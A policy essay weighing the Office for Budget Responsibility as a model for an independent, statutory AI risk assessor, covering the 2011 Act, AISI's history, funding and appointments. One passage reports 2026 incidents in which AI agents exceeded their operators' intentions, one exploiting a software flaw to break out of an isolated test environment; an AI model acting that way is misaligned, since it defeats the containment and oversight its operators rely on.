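# The Office for Budget Responsibility as a model for independent AI risk assessment

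## What is the Office for Budget Responsibility, and why propose one for AI?

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the public body that makes the British government's official forecasts of the economy and the public finances. It started work in May 2010, and an Act of Parliament made it permanent in 2011. At least twice a year it publishes estimates of what the government will raise, spend and borrow over the next five years. It also judges whether the government is on course to meet its own targets, but it has no power to change a tax or stop a budget.

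The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The government founded it in 2023, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties.

Both bodies are assessors, which examine a matter and report their findings but cannot order anyone to act on them. A regulator has legal power to set or enforce requirements, demand information, impose penalties or halt an activity. The case for an AI body modelled on the OBR is for an assessor, and it starts from a similarity between two conflicts of interest. Before 2010, chancellors, Britain's finance ministers, controlled the forecasts by which the public judged their budgets. Today, the ministers who promote AI as a source of growth also oversee the official work on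 its dangers.

### The Treasury's forecasts before 2010

The borrowing figure in a budget depends as much on an economic forecast as on decisions about tax and spending. Faster growth brings in more tax and shrinks the deficit without higher tax rates or spending cuts. If a government collects £600 billion a year and its forecasters expect receipts to grow by 5% a year instead of 4%, their forecast for receipts in the fifth year will be about £36 billion higher. Nobody can prove at the time that 5% is wrong. Without lying, a chancellor who wants to avoid a tax rise can choose forecasts at the optimistic end of what economists would consider reasonable, budget after budget.

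*Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank, says that before the OBR was created, the Treasury produced the forecasts for budgets and spending reviews and the chancellor signed them off. This gave chancellors every opportunity to influence the forecasts, which were consistently too optimistic. Andy King, who later helped to lead the OBR, has called its forecasting a guard against "politically motivated wishful thinking".

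Parliament had already tried milder remedies, and HM Treasury's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011), the explanatory notes to the OBR's founding Act, lists them. The Industry Act 1975 obliged the Treasury to publish economic forecasts twice a year. From 1998 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, examined the main assumptions behind each budget. The Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010 wrote targets for borrowing and debt into law. Under all three measures, the chancellor still decided what the forecast was. The 2011 reform changed this so that, in the Treasury's words, it would "no longer be the Chancellor of the day who is responsible" for the judgements in the forecast.

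Those milder remedies are also the first to come to mind for AI. Requiring ministers to publish an annual statement of AI risk, and an auditor to review its assumptions, would resemble the British fiscal system of 1998 more than the OBR.

### From interim office to statutory body

The Conservative Party promised an independent forecaster in its 2010 manifesto. On 17 May 2010, within days of taking office, the new coalition government set one up on an interim basis, without legislation. The economist Sir Alan Budd led it, with Geoffrey Dicks and Graham Parker as the other two members.

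On 14 June they published a forecast of the public finances the new government had inherited. Eight days later, alongside the Budget, they published a second forecast that included all the new measures. They also certified the Treasury's estimates of what each measure would cost or raise, and judged whether the plans gave the government a better than even chance of meeting its fiscal mandate, the set of targets it had just announced. They did not comment on whether the targets were good.

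In *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility*, Budd, Dicks and Parker (2010) wrote to the Chancellor in July about what a permanent office should look like. They first asked what problem the office was meant to solve, since the answer would settle much of its design. They concluded from the Conservatives' own pre-election plan that the problem was political influence over official forecasts. They also quoted the plan's explanation of how a body without powers could have an effect. A fiscal council's strength would come from its independence, its credibility and its "ability to create strong political pressure for responsible fiscal policy", while elected politicians would still decide tax and spending. An AI assessor modelled on the OBR would have to rely on the same strengths.

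Staffing the OBR was difficult because a budget forecast, at its peak, occupied more than 100 people across the Treasury, the tax authority and the welfare department, most of whom did other work between forecasts. Budd and his colleagues ruled out hiring a second set of staff, who would have cost too much and had little to do for long stretches of the year. They proposed that the OBR employ the core forecasters itself, continue to use officials elsewhere in government, and accept full responsibility for every judgement.

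Budd and colleagues stated "without reservation" that no minister had been involved in the OBR's forecasts at any stage. Even without proof of ministerial interference, some observers doubted their independence because they worked inside the Treasury building and relied on Treasury staff. Budd and colleagues advised moving the OBR out of the building and giving Parliament a part in choosing its leaders.

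The government accepted a role for Parliament. The Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the Treasury, approved Robert Chote as the first permanent chair after a hearing on 16 September 2010, and he took up the post on 4 October. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 (the 2011 Act) became law on 22 March 2011 and put the OBR on a statutory footing. This means that its existence and duties are laid down in an Act of Parliament, so a minister cannot simply close it. The OBR is a non-departmental public body, which is a type of arm's-length body, the general name for public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. An arm's-length body need not have a statutory footing, and some sit inside a department, but the OBR has a statutory footing and works at a distance from ministers. The 2011 Act also gives it discretion over its methods and a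 right to information held by government.

### What the OBR produces

The OBR's published work follows a fixed calendar. By the accounts of the Institute for Government and HM Treasury, the main items are:

- two or more forecasts a year of the economy and the public finances, each looking at least five years ahead
- an assessment of whether the government is meeting, or likely to meet, its fiscal mandate
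- a report on long-term sustainability and on risks to the public finances, such as an ageing population or a financial crisis
- an evaluation of its own past forecasts against the outturn, the figure that each quantity turned out to have
- a report on trends in welfare spending
- scrutiny of the Treasury's costings of tax measures at each budget

The OBR also forecasts the taxes that the Scottish and Welsh governments control. In late November 2025, the government announced that the OBR would check the fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, while still publishing two forecasts, according to The Week's *How the Office for Budget Responsibility became a lightning rod for criticism*.

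The OBR does all this with a small staff, which Wikipedia's article *Office for Budget Responsibility* puts at 54 in 2024/25. The chair and two senior colleagues make up the Budget Responsibility Committee, which signs off the forecasts and the main reports. Two non-executive directors sit with them on an oversight board, and a panel of 26 outside experts comments on methods. The OBR can stay this small because government departments still hold the detailed data and do much of the calculation, much as Budd and his colleagues recommended. An AI assessor could not assume the same help, because private companies hold most of the information it would need.

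Chancellors are free to reject the OBR's forecasts, but the Treasury no longer makes a rival one, so in practice they build budgets on the OBR's numbers. When the OBR began, the Chancellor kept the right to disagree with its forecasts but said that a chancellor who did so would have to explain why to Parliament. The OBR's forecast errors have been smaller on average than the Treasury's were in the decade before 2010, though still large in some years.

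### The AI Security Institute

AISI is younger than the OBR and has a less settled history. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that both assessed the risks of advanced AI and promoted the technology, by finding uses for it in public services and building up British capability. The government separated these two jobs in early November 2023, as it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that safety research and testing would go to a new AI Safety Institute, while the promotional work would stay with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The split was modest, because the new institute was also part of DSIT and the same secretary of state remained responsible for both promotion and assessment.

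In February 2025 the secretary of state, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle's letter about the change, *Letter AI Security Institute*, shows that the minister sets the agenda. He wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from.

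The institute mainly tests frontier models, often before their developers release them. It publishes some of its results, and ministers use them. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, cited an AISI finding from May 2026 on the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete (Narayan, 2026). The length of those tasks had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. AISI also helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and several other national institutes now use its free testing software, Inspect. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said AISI had over a hundred technical experts. That is about twice the OBR's entire staff.

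Companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily, and it cannot require a developer to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement proved in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Withholding the models broke no British law, and AISI had no legal means of getting them sooner.

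AISI's place in government has also changed, so older descriptions of it are now wrong. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and shared out its functions. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AISI among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. A Cabinet Office press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), more precisely names the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which houses the Prime Minister's own staff and core Cabinet Office functions. The official government page for AISI also describes it as part of the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, the page on AISI's own website carrying its directors' open letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still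 had a footer placing the institute in DSIT.

Ministers have therefore renamed AISI, redirected it and moved it to a different department in under three years, all without needing an Act of Parliament. How easily they did this is what matters for the comparison with the OBR, whether or not the latest move was wise. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, thinks that move was a mistake, partly because the minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments instead of one.

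### Promoter and judge

The reorganisation brought the promotion of AI and the assessment of its risks closer together than they had been since 2023. The Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet also contains a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office says its remit is to use AI to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity across the country". Narayan leads the Taskforce, and Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it.

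Some of the same people work on both sides. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's Chief Technology Officer. Leung then became both AISI's Vice-Chair and Security Advisor to the Taskforce. In the announcement, Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked Leung in one sentence for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. There is a good argument for such arrangements, because few people understand frontier AI well and a Prime Minister is better off with advice from someone who has seen the test results. But nobody at the OBR could advise the Chancellor on how to promote growth and then sign off the growth forecast.

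Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026 shows how the two roles mix. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The statement opened with AI's promise for growth, medicine and public services and the government's determination to seize it. It then described the incidents in some detail and offered the reassurance that existing good practice in security, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

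That may well be right, but it is a contestable technical estimate on which a policy's prospects depend, and the 2011 Act took that sort of judgement away from chancellors. Here it came from the minister responsible for both the policy and one of the organisations that had an incident. A reader of the statement cannot tell whether "almost certainly" is the judgement of AISI's scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre or the minister's office, whereas an OBR forecast is known to be the OBR's own.

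The reformers of 2010 could compare a long run of Treasury forecasts with what happened. No such series exists for official judgements of AI risk, which weakens the case for reform considerably, because the argument has to rest on ministers' incentives and not on a demonstrated bias. The evidence that does exist looks fairly good for AISI. It investigated its own incident and published the results, and its finding about cyber tasks was not reassuring. The direction of any bias is also less obvious. A chancellor nearly always gains from a more optimistic forecast, at least until the next election. A minister for AI wants investment and adoption, which is a reason to play down dangers, but would also be blamed if a disaster followed an official assurance of safety.

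Still, there was no proven interference in the interim OBR's work either, and its location alone led to some loss of trust. AISI is now closer to the Prime Minister than Budd's team was to the Chancellor. If AISI one day reports that a model is safe enough, and the government's growth plans depend on that model, people will have the same reason to wonder whether the government influenced the finding.

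### The Office for Superintelligence

The clearest proposal to borrow the OBR's design came in June 2025 from Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London. Ed de Minckwitz (2025), a former senior special adviser in Downing Street, argued in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* that Britain's political and administrative structures were badly suited to the speed and scale of technological change, and that the country risked falling behind economically and geopolitically. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work.

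The paper's main institutional idea was an Office for Superintelligence. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, it would operate like the OBR, giving expert guidance to public bodies and auditing how well the government had prepared for the technology. The paper also proposed a "superintelligence council" of AI ministers, one in each department, who would draw up rolling five-year and ten-year plans. Senior officials would have to train in AI. In the foreword, William Hague, the former Conservative leader, treated the case for embracing AI as settled and discussed how the state should reorganise itself around it.

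The OBR is only partly a model for this proposal, because it does not give guidance. The interim body was not asked for policy advice and gave none, and under the 2011 Act the OBR may not examine what alternative policies would achieve. An office that tells hospitals and councils how to use AI would have a different role, and might later audit the results of its own advice. The audit of preparedness is closer to what the OBR does. The government would be under examination, would have an obvious interest in a favourable result, and would hold most of the evidence, all of which was true of the public finances in 2010.

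Neither task involves assessing AI models. An auditor of preparedness might ask whether the health service has a plan for a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It would not test whether a particular model can carry out such attacks, or whether its developer's safeguards hold. AISI does that work, on the products of private companies, most of them foreign. Auditing preparedness and assessing models do depend on each other, since nobody can say whether a power grid is ready without some estimate of what it has to be ready for. But a government could create the Office for Superintelligence exactly as Policy Exchange described it and leave the assessment of frontier models where it is now, in the Prime Minister's department.

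The paper's endorsers included Simon Case, a former head of the civil service; Oliver Dowden, a former Conservative deputy prime minister; and Kanishka Narayan, then a Labour backbencher. Narayan joined the government three months later. He was a junior minister in DSIT from 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 and then became Minister for AI, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. By October 2026 he held that post with a seat at the cabinet table.

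Narayan's endorsement is weak evidence that he supports any particular recommendation in the think-tank paper, which runs to 107 pages and which he signed as a backbencher. The measures in his September statement include money for biosecurity and incident response, a cyber security bill and new technical guidance, but no independent assessor. In his October speech, he cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a historical precedent. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until the state had inspectors to enforce them. Inspectors who enforce the law are regulators, so this precedent supports creating a regulator rather than a body like the OBR.

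### Neighbouring proposals

Few other proposals for AI name the OBR, but several describe a similar body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* proposed making AISI an independent, technical arm's-length body without regulatory powers, which would make it like the OBR in most respects. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Three lines of defence*, written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry during the Covid-19 pandemic, proposed a National Extreme Risks Institute to cover pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes as well as AI. The institute would be legally independent of government and able to raise its own money, with a staff of 13 and a budget of about £1 million a year. It would audit the state's handling of these risks and advise on them. Like the Office for Superintelligence, it would mainly examine the government's conduct.

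Others want a body with powers beyond assessment. The campaign group ControlAI has asked for AISI to become a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards on frontier models. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in British arrangements.

In August 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the Chancellor would commission the OBR to produce an AI impact assessment. Emma Reynolds replied for the Treasury that any estimate of AI's impact within the forecasts was a matter for the OBR, which "has discretion over the contents of its publications" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By contrast, seven months earlier a minister in the same government had written about instructing AISI what to test.

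## How does the 2011 Act protect the OBR's judgement?

The discretion that Emma Reynolds cited comes from section 5 of the 2011 Act. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's website, three other documents add detail. In the Charter for Budget Responsibility, the Treasury sets out the government's fiscal targets and gives the OBR guidance. A framework document covers the OBR's governance, and a memorandum of understanding covers its work with the departments that supply its data.

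These documents differ in how easily a government can change them. Amending the Act takes another Act, and amending the Charter takes a vote of the House of Commons. The OBR and the departments can revise the other two by agreement. A promise in the Charter is therefore weaker than one in the Act, and the promise about the OBR's budget appears only in the Charter.

### A duty in one sentence

Section 3 makes the OBR a "body corporate", a legal person that can employ staff and sign contracts in its own name. AISI is part of a government department and is not a legal person, so an Act for an AI assessor would need the same clause.

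Section 4(1) gives the OBR its main duty, which is to "examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". The Act does not define sustainability. HM Treasury confirmed in its explanatory notes that the OBR may go beyond the reports the Act lists, provided that the subject bears on the main duty. The OBR did not need a minister to extend its remit before it published a study in July 2025. That study covered the cost of the state pension, the risks in the public sector's balance sheet and the damage that climate change could do to the economy, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

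The AI counterpart might be a duty "to examine and report on the risks of frontier AI". Limiting the duty to "security risks" would write into law the focus that Peter Kyle chose for AISI in 2025. The broader wording would also cover job losses and AI systems that escape their operators' control, and would let the assessor examine new dangers without asking permission. But people disagree more about what counts as an AI risk than about what counts as public borrowing, so a broad duty would lead to arguments about what the assessor had left out.

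The 2011 Act gives the OBR a broad remit but makes some of its work compulsory. The OBR must produce two forecasts a year and annual reports on the fiscal mandate, its past forecasts and long-term sustainability. Every report must explain its main assumptions and the main risks that the OBR considered. An AI assessor could similarly be required to assess twice a year what frontier models can do and may soon be able to do. Each year, it could also have to analyse longer-term risks and compare its earlier judgements with what happened.

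In November 2025 the government announced a move to a single yearly assessment of the fiscal mandate. This required a change to the list, which the Finance Act 2026 made, starting with the financial year 2025-26. When it published the *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026), the government explained that it was acting on advice from the International Monetary Fund. The change seems to have done little harm. The OBR's leaders wrote that it left more room in their March 2026 forecast for long-term problems and for the uncertainty around their central estimates.

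The government used a finance bill to rewrite one of the OBR's duties. Even with a Commons majority, it had to act in public and get Parliament's agreement, whereas Kyle could change AISI's priorities by letter. An Act would give an AI assessor the same protection, but it could not make the assessor's duties permanent.

### Discretion over judgements, but not over dates

Under section 5, the OBR has "complete discretion" in performing its main duty, provided it acts "objectively, transparently and impartially". Section 7 also requires it to aim to be efficient and cost-effective. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Autumn 2025* (2026), this discretion covers the OBR's methods, judgements, the content of its publications and its research programme. The Chancellor and the Treasury Committee can each ask for analysis, but the OBR decides whether to do it.

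The November 2025 Budget tested this protection. After a review over the summer, the OBR cut its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Higher forecasts for inflation and wages offset much of the damage to the public finances, but the government had so little room within its targets that even small revisions attracted intense attention. The Chancellor had no power to make the OBR keep the old figure. In June 2026, the OBR's two remaining senior members wrote that no minister, adviser or official had pressed them to change any of that year's analysis. This is the OBR's own account, but a false one would be risky because the Treasury officials who worked on the forecasts could contradict it.

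For an AI assessor, the same clause would cover the choice of models, the tests, the interpretation of the results and the wording of the summary. If such an assessor had existed, readers of Narayan's September 2026 statement could have checked whether its reassurance about that summer's incidents was the assessor's published judgement or only the minister's.

Section 6 allows the Treasury to give the OBR guidance through the Charter on matters such as the timing of forecasts, but the guidance "must not make provision about the methods" by which the OBR makes them. Without this rule, a chancellor who could not alter a forecast directly might have influenced it by dictating the methods. The OBR must act consistently with the guidance, and the Treasury must publish any change to it in draft at least 28 days before laying the new Charter before Parliament.

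The Chancellor still has some influence through control of the forecast dates. According to the OBR's answers to common questions, it produces a forecast only when the government formally requests one, normally with ten weeks' notice. The Chancellor also decides how far ahead the forecast looks, with a minimum of five years. The OBR sets the dates of its other reports, and since 2024 section 4A has allowed it to report on its own initiative on some large measures announced without a forecast.

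This arrangement suits budgets because the Chancellor chooses when they happen, but no minister chooses when an American company releases a model. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, as AISI found, it will more than double in the six months between two scheduled reports. An AI version of section 6 could let ministers require reports by certain dates, but it would also have to leave the assessor free to publish at any other time.

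### The bar on alternative policies

Section 5(3) limits the discretion that section 5(1) grants. The OBR must have regard to the government's policies but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". If a chancellor raises income tax, the OBR can estimate the revenue, but not what a VAT rise would have brought in instead. Nor can it cost an opposition party's manifesto. The Charter also bars it from commenting on whether policies are good. It may still examine scenarios that do not involve policy, such as a faster-ageing population.

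The Treasury Committee questioned this bar in 2010. It wanted the law to leave the OBR free to work on political parties' fiscal policies, along lines Robert Chote had suggested. HM Treasury's *Government response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010) rejected the idea. Ministers feared that an OBR seen to "advocate or arbitrate between alternative scenarios" would lose its reputation for impartiality. They also pointed out that the civil service code tightly limits work on other parties' policies. Parliament discussed the question again in 2014, and a Treasury review in 2015 recommended leaving the law unchanged.

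The bar on examining alternative policies helps keep the OBR out of party arguments. No party can quote an OBR costing of its rival's plans in an election campaign. When the OBR finds that a budget will miss the government's targets, the Chancellor cannot easily accuse it of preferring the opposition's budget, because it has never examined one.

Dutch experience suggests that an assessor can keep its reputation without a rule against examining opposition parties' policies. The CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis examines them, and Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, called it one of the oldest and most respected bodies of its kind. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only the CPB, the OBR and a Belgian body produce their governments' official forecasts. Coalition government may make the Dutch practice easier,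 since parties there expect to bargain over one another's plans.

An AI assessor would lose more from this bar than the OBR does. If it found that a new model gave a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, ministers would want to know what would reduce the risk. The developer could filter the model's answers, check the identity of its users, remove some material from the training data or delay the release. Estimating how well each of these works is a technical job, and the team that ran the original test could often do it by repeating the test with the safeguard switched on. Without those estimates, the assessor could warn of a danger but not say whether it was easy to fix. AISI already helps developers strengthen their safeguards, so a strict bar might end useful work.

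If section 5(3) were copied word for word, an AI risk assessor could not study alternatives to government policies. It could still compare companies' voluntary safeguards, such as filters, because these are not government policies. But once the government required a particular safeguard by law, a stricter requirement would count as an alternative policy, and the assessor could not study it. The assessor would have to stop making such comparisons when Parliament most needed to know whether it had chosen the right safeguard.

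In fiscal policy, outsiders can do the work that the OBR is not allowed to do. Think tanks use published data to cost alternative taxes, and the OBR gives them a "ready reckoner" for estimating how changes in the economy affect the public finances. Outsiders rarely have the access to unreleased models that they would need to do the same for AI.

A better clause would let the assessor estimate the effect of any safeguard, whether or not the law requires it, and forbid only judgements about what the law should be. The assessor could then report that a filter blocked nine attempts in ten and leave ministers to decide whether to make it compulsory. This would bring the assessor closer to politics than the OBR is. An official finding that a cheap safeguard works is hard to separate from a demand to adopt it, and the companies that would bear the cost would dispute the estimate. The change still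 seems worthwhile, because an assessor that could not discuss safeguards would be of limited use to the people who have to choose them.

### The government writes its own targets

Ministers and Parliament, not the OBR, decide what counts as responsible fiscal policy. Under section 1, the Treasury writes the fiscal mandate into the Charter and the Commons approves it. At present, the government must raise enough revenue to cover its day-to-day spending by 2029-30. It has also set supplementary targets for debt and welfare spending. The Chancellor may suspend these targets in an emergency, after asking the OBR how severe the shock is, and must justify the suspension to Parliament. Chancellors have changed the targets repeatedly.

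MPs, ministers and Chote agreed in 2010 that elected politicians should set the targets. An honest assessor may therefore have to certify that a government has met a poor target. Wired-Gov's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) records that the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee found a flaw in the debt target in April 2026. Debt has to be falling only by the third year of a forecast that rolls forward annually, so a government can meet the target with "promises of policy action which are never fulfilled". The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, even when it has reason to doubt that the policy will last. It can describe the risk, but the promise still counts towards the target.

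An AI assessor could judge the government against a target only if ministers first wrote one, for example that no model on sale in Britain should give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Ministers would have an interest in keeping the target vague. If the assessor had to treat announced safeguards as though they already worked, it could report a low risk because of filters that did not yet exist. An AI Act could avoid this by requiring two estimates, one with the safeguards now in place and the other with those that ministers or companies have promised.

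### Grant, staff and Crown status

The OBR's protection is weakest on funding. Under paragraph 17 of Schedule 1 to the 2011 Act, the Treasury "may" pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", on any conditions it considers appropriate. The Act sets no minimum and does not require the Treasury to pay anything. The Treasury therefore controls the budget of the body that assesses its plans.

In 2010, MPs wanted the OBR to be a non-ministerial department, which has its own budget and no minister in charge. They also wanted a later review to consider making it a parliamentary body, with a House of Commons committee setting its resources. HM Treasury replied that a separate department would be poor value for such a small organisation, and that the OBR should answer to the Chancellor as well as to Parliament because it produces the government's official forecasts. As a compromise, the Treasury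 offered a budget covering several years, a separate line in its published spending plans and the right for the OBR to send Parliament its own memorandum about those plans.

In the current Charter, the Treasury goes further and promises the OBR a budget that always extends at least three years ahead. It has set the budget at £6.372 million a year from 2025-26 to 2027-28. When the OBR published those figures in June 2026, less than two years of the settlement remained, so the Treasury already needed to extend it to keep the promise. The budget is also fixed in cash terms, so on the OBR's March 2026 inflation forecast it will buy about 4% less in the third year than in the first.

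There is little sign that the Treasury has used the grant as a punishment. The government expected the OBR to have about 20 staff in 2010, and the OBR had 55 by March 2026. It spent £5.99 million in 2025-26, which was under its budget. Parliament's support also makes a hostile cut risky for a chancellor. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) reports that MPs rejected calls in September 2026 to fundamentally change the OBR's position or independence. A new AI assessor would have the same legal weakness without the support that the OBR has built up over fifteen years.

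The OBR hires and dismisses its own staff, who are civil servants, but the Minister for the Civil Service (the Prime Minister) must approve their pay and conditions. The Treasury sets the pay of the three senior members. It also provides the OBR's personnel, payroll, finance and procurement services and runs the computer network, where the OBR keeps its files in a separate section.

In November 2025, a misconfigured website let outsiders read the OBR's forecast before the Chancellor had delivered the Budget. Hughes resigned, and the OBR now publishes its most sensitive reports on the government's website. Its founders had thought a separate site was important for showing independence, but its non-executive members concluded that a small organisation could not sensibly pay for security as strong as the government's. An AI assessor might hold detailed instructions for defeating a model's safeguards,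 which would be more dangerous to leak than a budget forecast, so it would have even more reason to rely on government systems. It would need its own locked section within them from the start.

Paragraph 7 provides that the OBR carries out its functions "on behalf of the Crown", which makes it legally part of the executive. In civil court cases, the law treats it as if it were a government department. Crown status matters less than the grant because it gives no minister a say in a forecast, but it does make the OBR harder for the public to see as separate from the government.

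### The National Audit Office

Part 2 of the same Act has a stronger arrangement for the National Audit Office (NAO), which it sets up in its present form under a head called the Comptroller and Auditor General. The Act gives both the Comptroller and the OBR "complete discretion", but the Comptroller is an officer of the House of Commons, and neither the NAO nor its staff serve the Crown.

Each year the NAO and the Comptroller estimate how much money they need and send the estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a body of MPs. The Commission reviews the estimate, makes any changes it thinks right, and presents it to the Commons. It must consider the Treasury's advice but may reject it. The Comptroller's salary does not need an annual vote and cannot depend on performance. The NAO also has more freedom over pay than the OBR because it does not need a minister's approval, though it must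 consider the case for keeping its terms broadly in line with those of civil servants.

The government justified funding the OBR differently from the NAO on the grounds that ministers use the OBR's forecasts to make policy, whereas the NAO audits for Parliament. Ministers would use an AI assessor's findings too, but the argument is weak because a department can rely on a body's findings without setting its budget. An AI Act could combine the OBR's duties with the NAO's funding arrangements. However, few MPs could tell whether computing costs were reasonable, and they might still rely on the Treasury's advice. The commission would need its own technical advisers.

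### What control of the grant would mean for AI

The OBR spends most of its money on staff and offices, and its total spending in 2025-26 came to about £109,000 per employee. AISI has over a hundred technical experts. At the OBR's cost per head, a hundred of them would need about £11 million a year, far more than the OBR's whole budget. The actual cost would be higher. The OBR already cannot match private-sector salaries for economists, according to its non-executive members, and AI companies pay scarce engineers much more than those salaries. If an AI assessor's staff were civil servants on the OBR's terms, the Prime Minister could limit its expertise by refusing to approve their pay, without changing its legal discretion.

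An AI assessor would also need computing power, which is a minor cost for a fiscal forecaster. Testing an AI agent means running it many times on long tasks, and the tasks are getting longer. At the rate AISI found, they would be almost 150 times as long after three years. Costs need not rise nearly as fast, since computing gets cheaper and testers can choose a sample of tasks, but nobody could set the assessor's budget three years ahead with much confidence. The flat settlement that gives the OBR stability could leave the assessor unable to test the newest models by the settlement's final year. A department that supplied computers instead of money could cause the same problem by putting the assessor's work at the back of the queue.

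A shortage of money would also distort the two bodies' findings differently. An OBR with fewer economists would probably make larger errors, but they could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. AI testers look for dangerous abilities by trying to draw them out of a model, and they find fewer when they try less hard. An underfunded AI assessor would therefore tend to produce reassuring reports, and readers could not easily tell a safe model from a poorly tested one.

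Ministers would also have less to lose from cutting the funding of an AI risk assessment body than from cutting the OBR's. The Treasury needs a forecast before it can present a Budget, so it would suffer if the OBR could not produce one. But a government can announce a plan for growth through AI without any assessment of the risks.

When the NAO examined the interim OBR in 2010, its criteria for independence included "control over sufficient resources". An AI Act should require the government to give the assessor enough money for the compulsory assessments. A parliamentary commission would review the amount, and the assessor could ask for more during the year if companies released more models than expected. The assessor should also have to list the tests it could not afford, so that readers could see where it had reported no problems because it had not tested for them.

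### External review

The Act requires the OBR's non-executive members to appoint, at least once every five years, an outside person or body to review its reports. The OBR must publish the review and lay it before Parliament. In November 2010 the government saw no need for a special provision on reviews, but the Act, passed four months later, included one.

There have been three such reviews, which the Office for Budget Responsibility's *External reviews* summarises. Kevin Page led the first in 2014 and found that the OBR had reduced perceptions of bias in official forecasts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported in 2020 that the OBR had reduced the bias itself. Laura van Geest, a former head of the CPB, led the third, which came out in February 2025 and made 11 recommendations. One was to fix the OBR's budget at least three years ahead, with no restrictions on how the OBR divided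 it between activities. The Treasury later adopted this recommendation in the Charter, giving the OBR a protection that MPs had failed to get written into the Act.

The review process has weaknesses. The OBR nominates the non-executive members who choose the reviewer, although the Chancellor appoints them. The Act also does not stop the Treasury from reviewing the body that assesses it. In 2015 the Chancellor asked the Treasury's chief economic adviser to review the OBR, and the Treasury Committee held a hearing on how the review was conducted.

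Five years between reviews would be too long for AI. AISI is only three years old, and tests that were demanding when it started may reveal little about current models. A review every year or two would be more useful, with the reviewers repeating a sample of the tests as well as reading the reports. Suitable reviewers would be hard to find, because many people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. The 2011 Act requires only that an OBR reviewer have relevant knowledge or experience. An AI Act would also need to exclude anyone with a financial interest in the models under review.

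## What does the Treasury Committee's veto over appointments achieve?

In practice, the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee exercise the OBR's discretion, because they may not delegate the forecasts or the main annual reports to staff. A chancellor who cannot alter a forecast might still try to choose compliant forecasters or intimidate those already in post. Schedule 1 to the Act makes both harder by giving MPs a veto.

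The Chancellor picks the chair, and picks the other two members after consulting the chair. Each needs relevant knowledge or experience, and none can take office until the Treasury Committee consents. Terms last five years and nobody may serve more than two. The Act allowed shorter first terms so that the three posts would fall vacant at different times, which makes it harder for one chancellor to replace all three members at once. The OBR's non-executive members do not need the Committee's consent, but they play no part in forecasting.

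George Osborne, the Chancellor who set up the OBR, offered MPs a "double lock" covering both the appointment and dismissal of its chair. He wanted there "to be absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body", as the Treasury Committee recalled in September 2026. The Committee asked for the same power over the other two members, and HM Treasury agreed in November 2010. The Committee also said it would judge candidates on personal independence and professional competence, and it still does.

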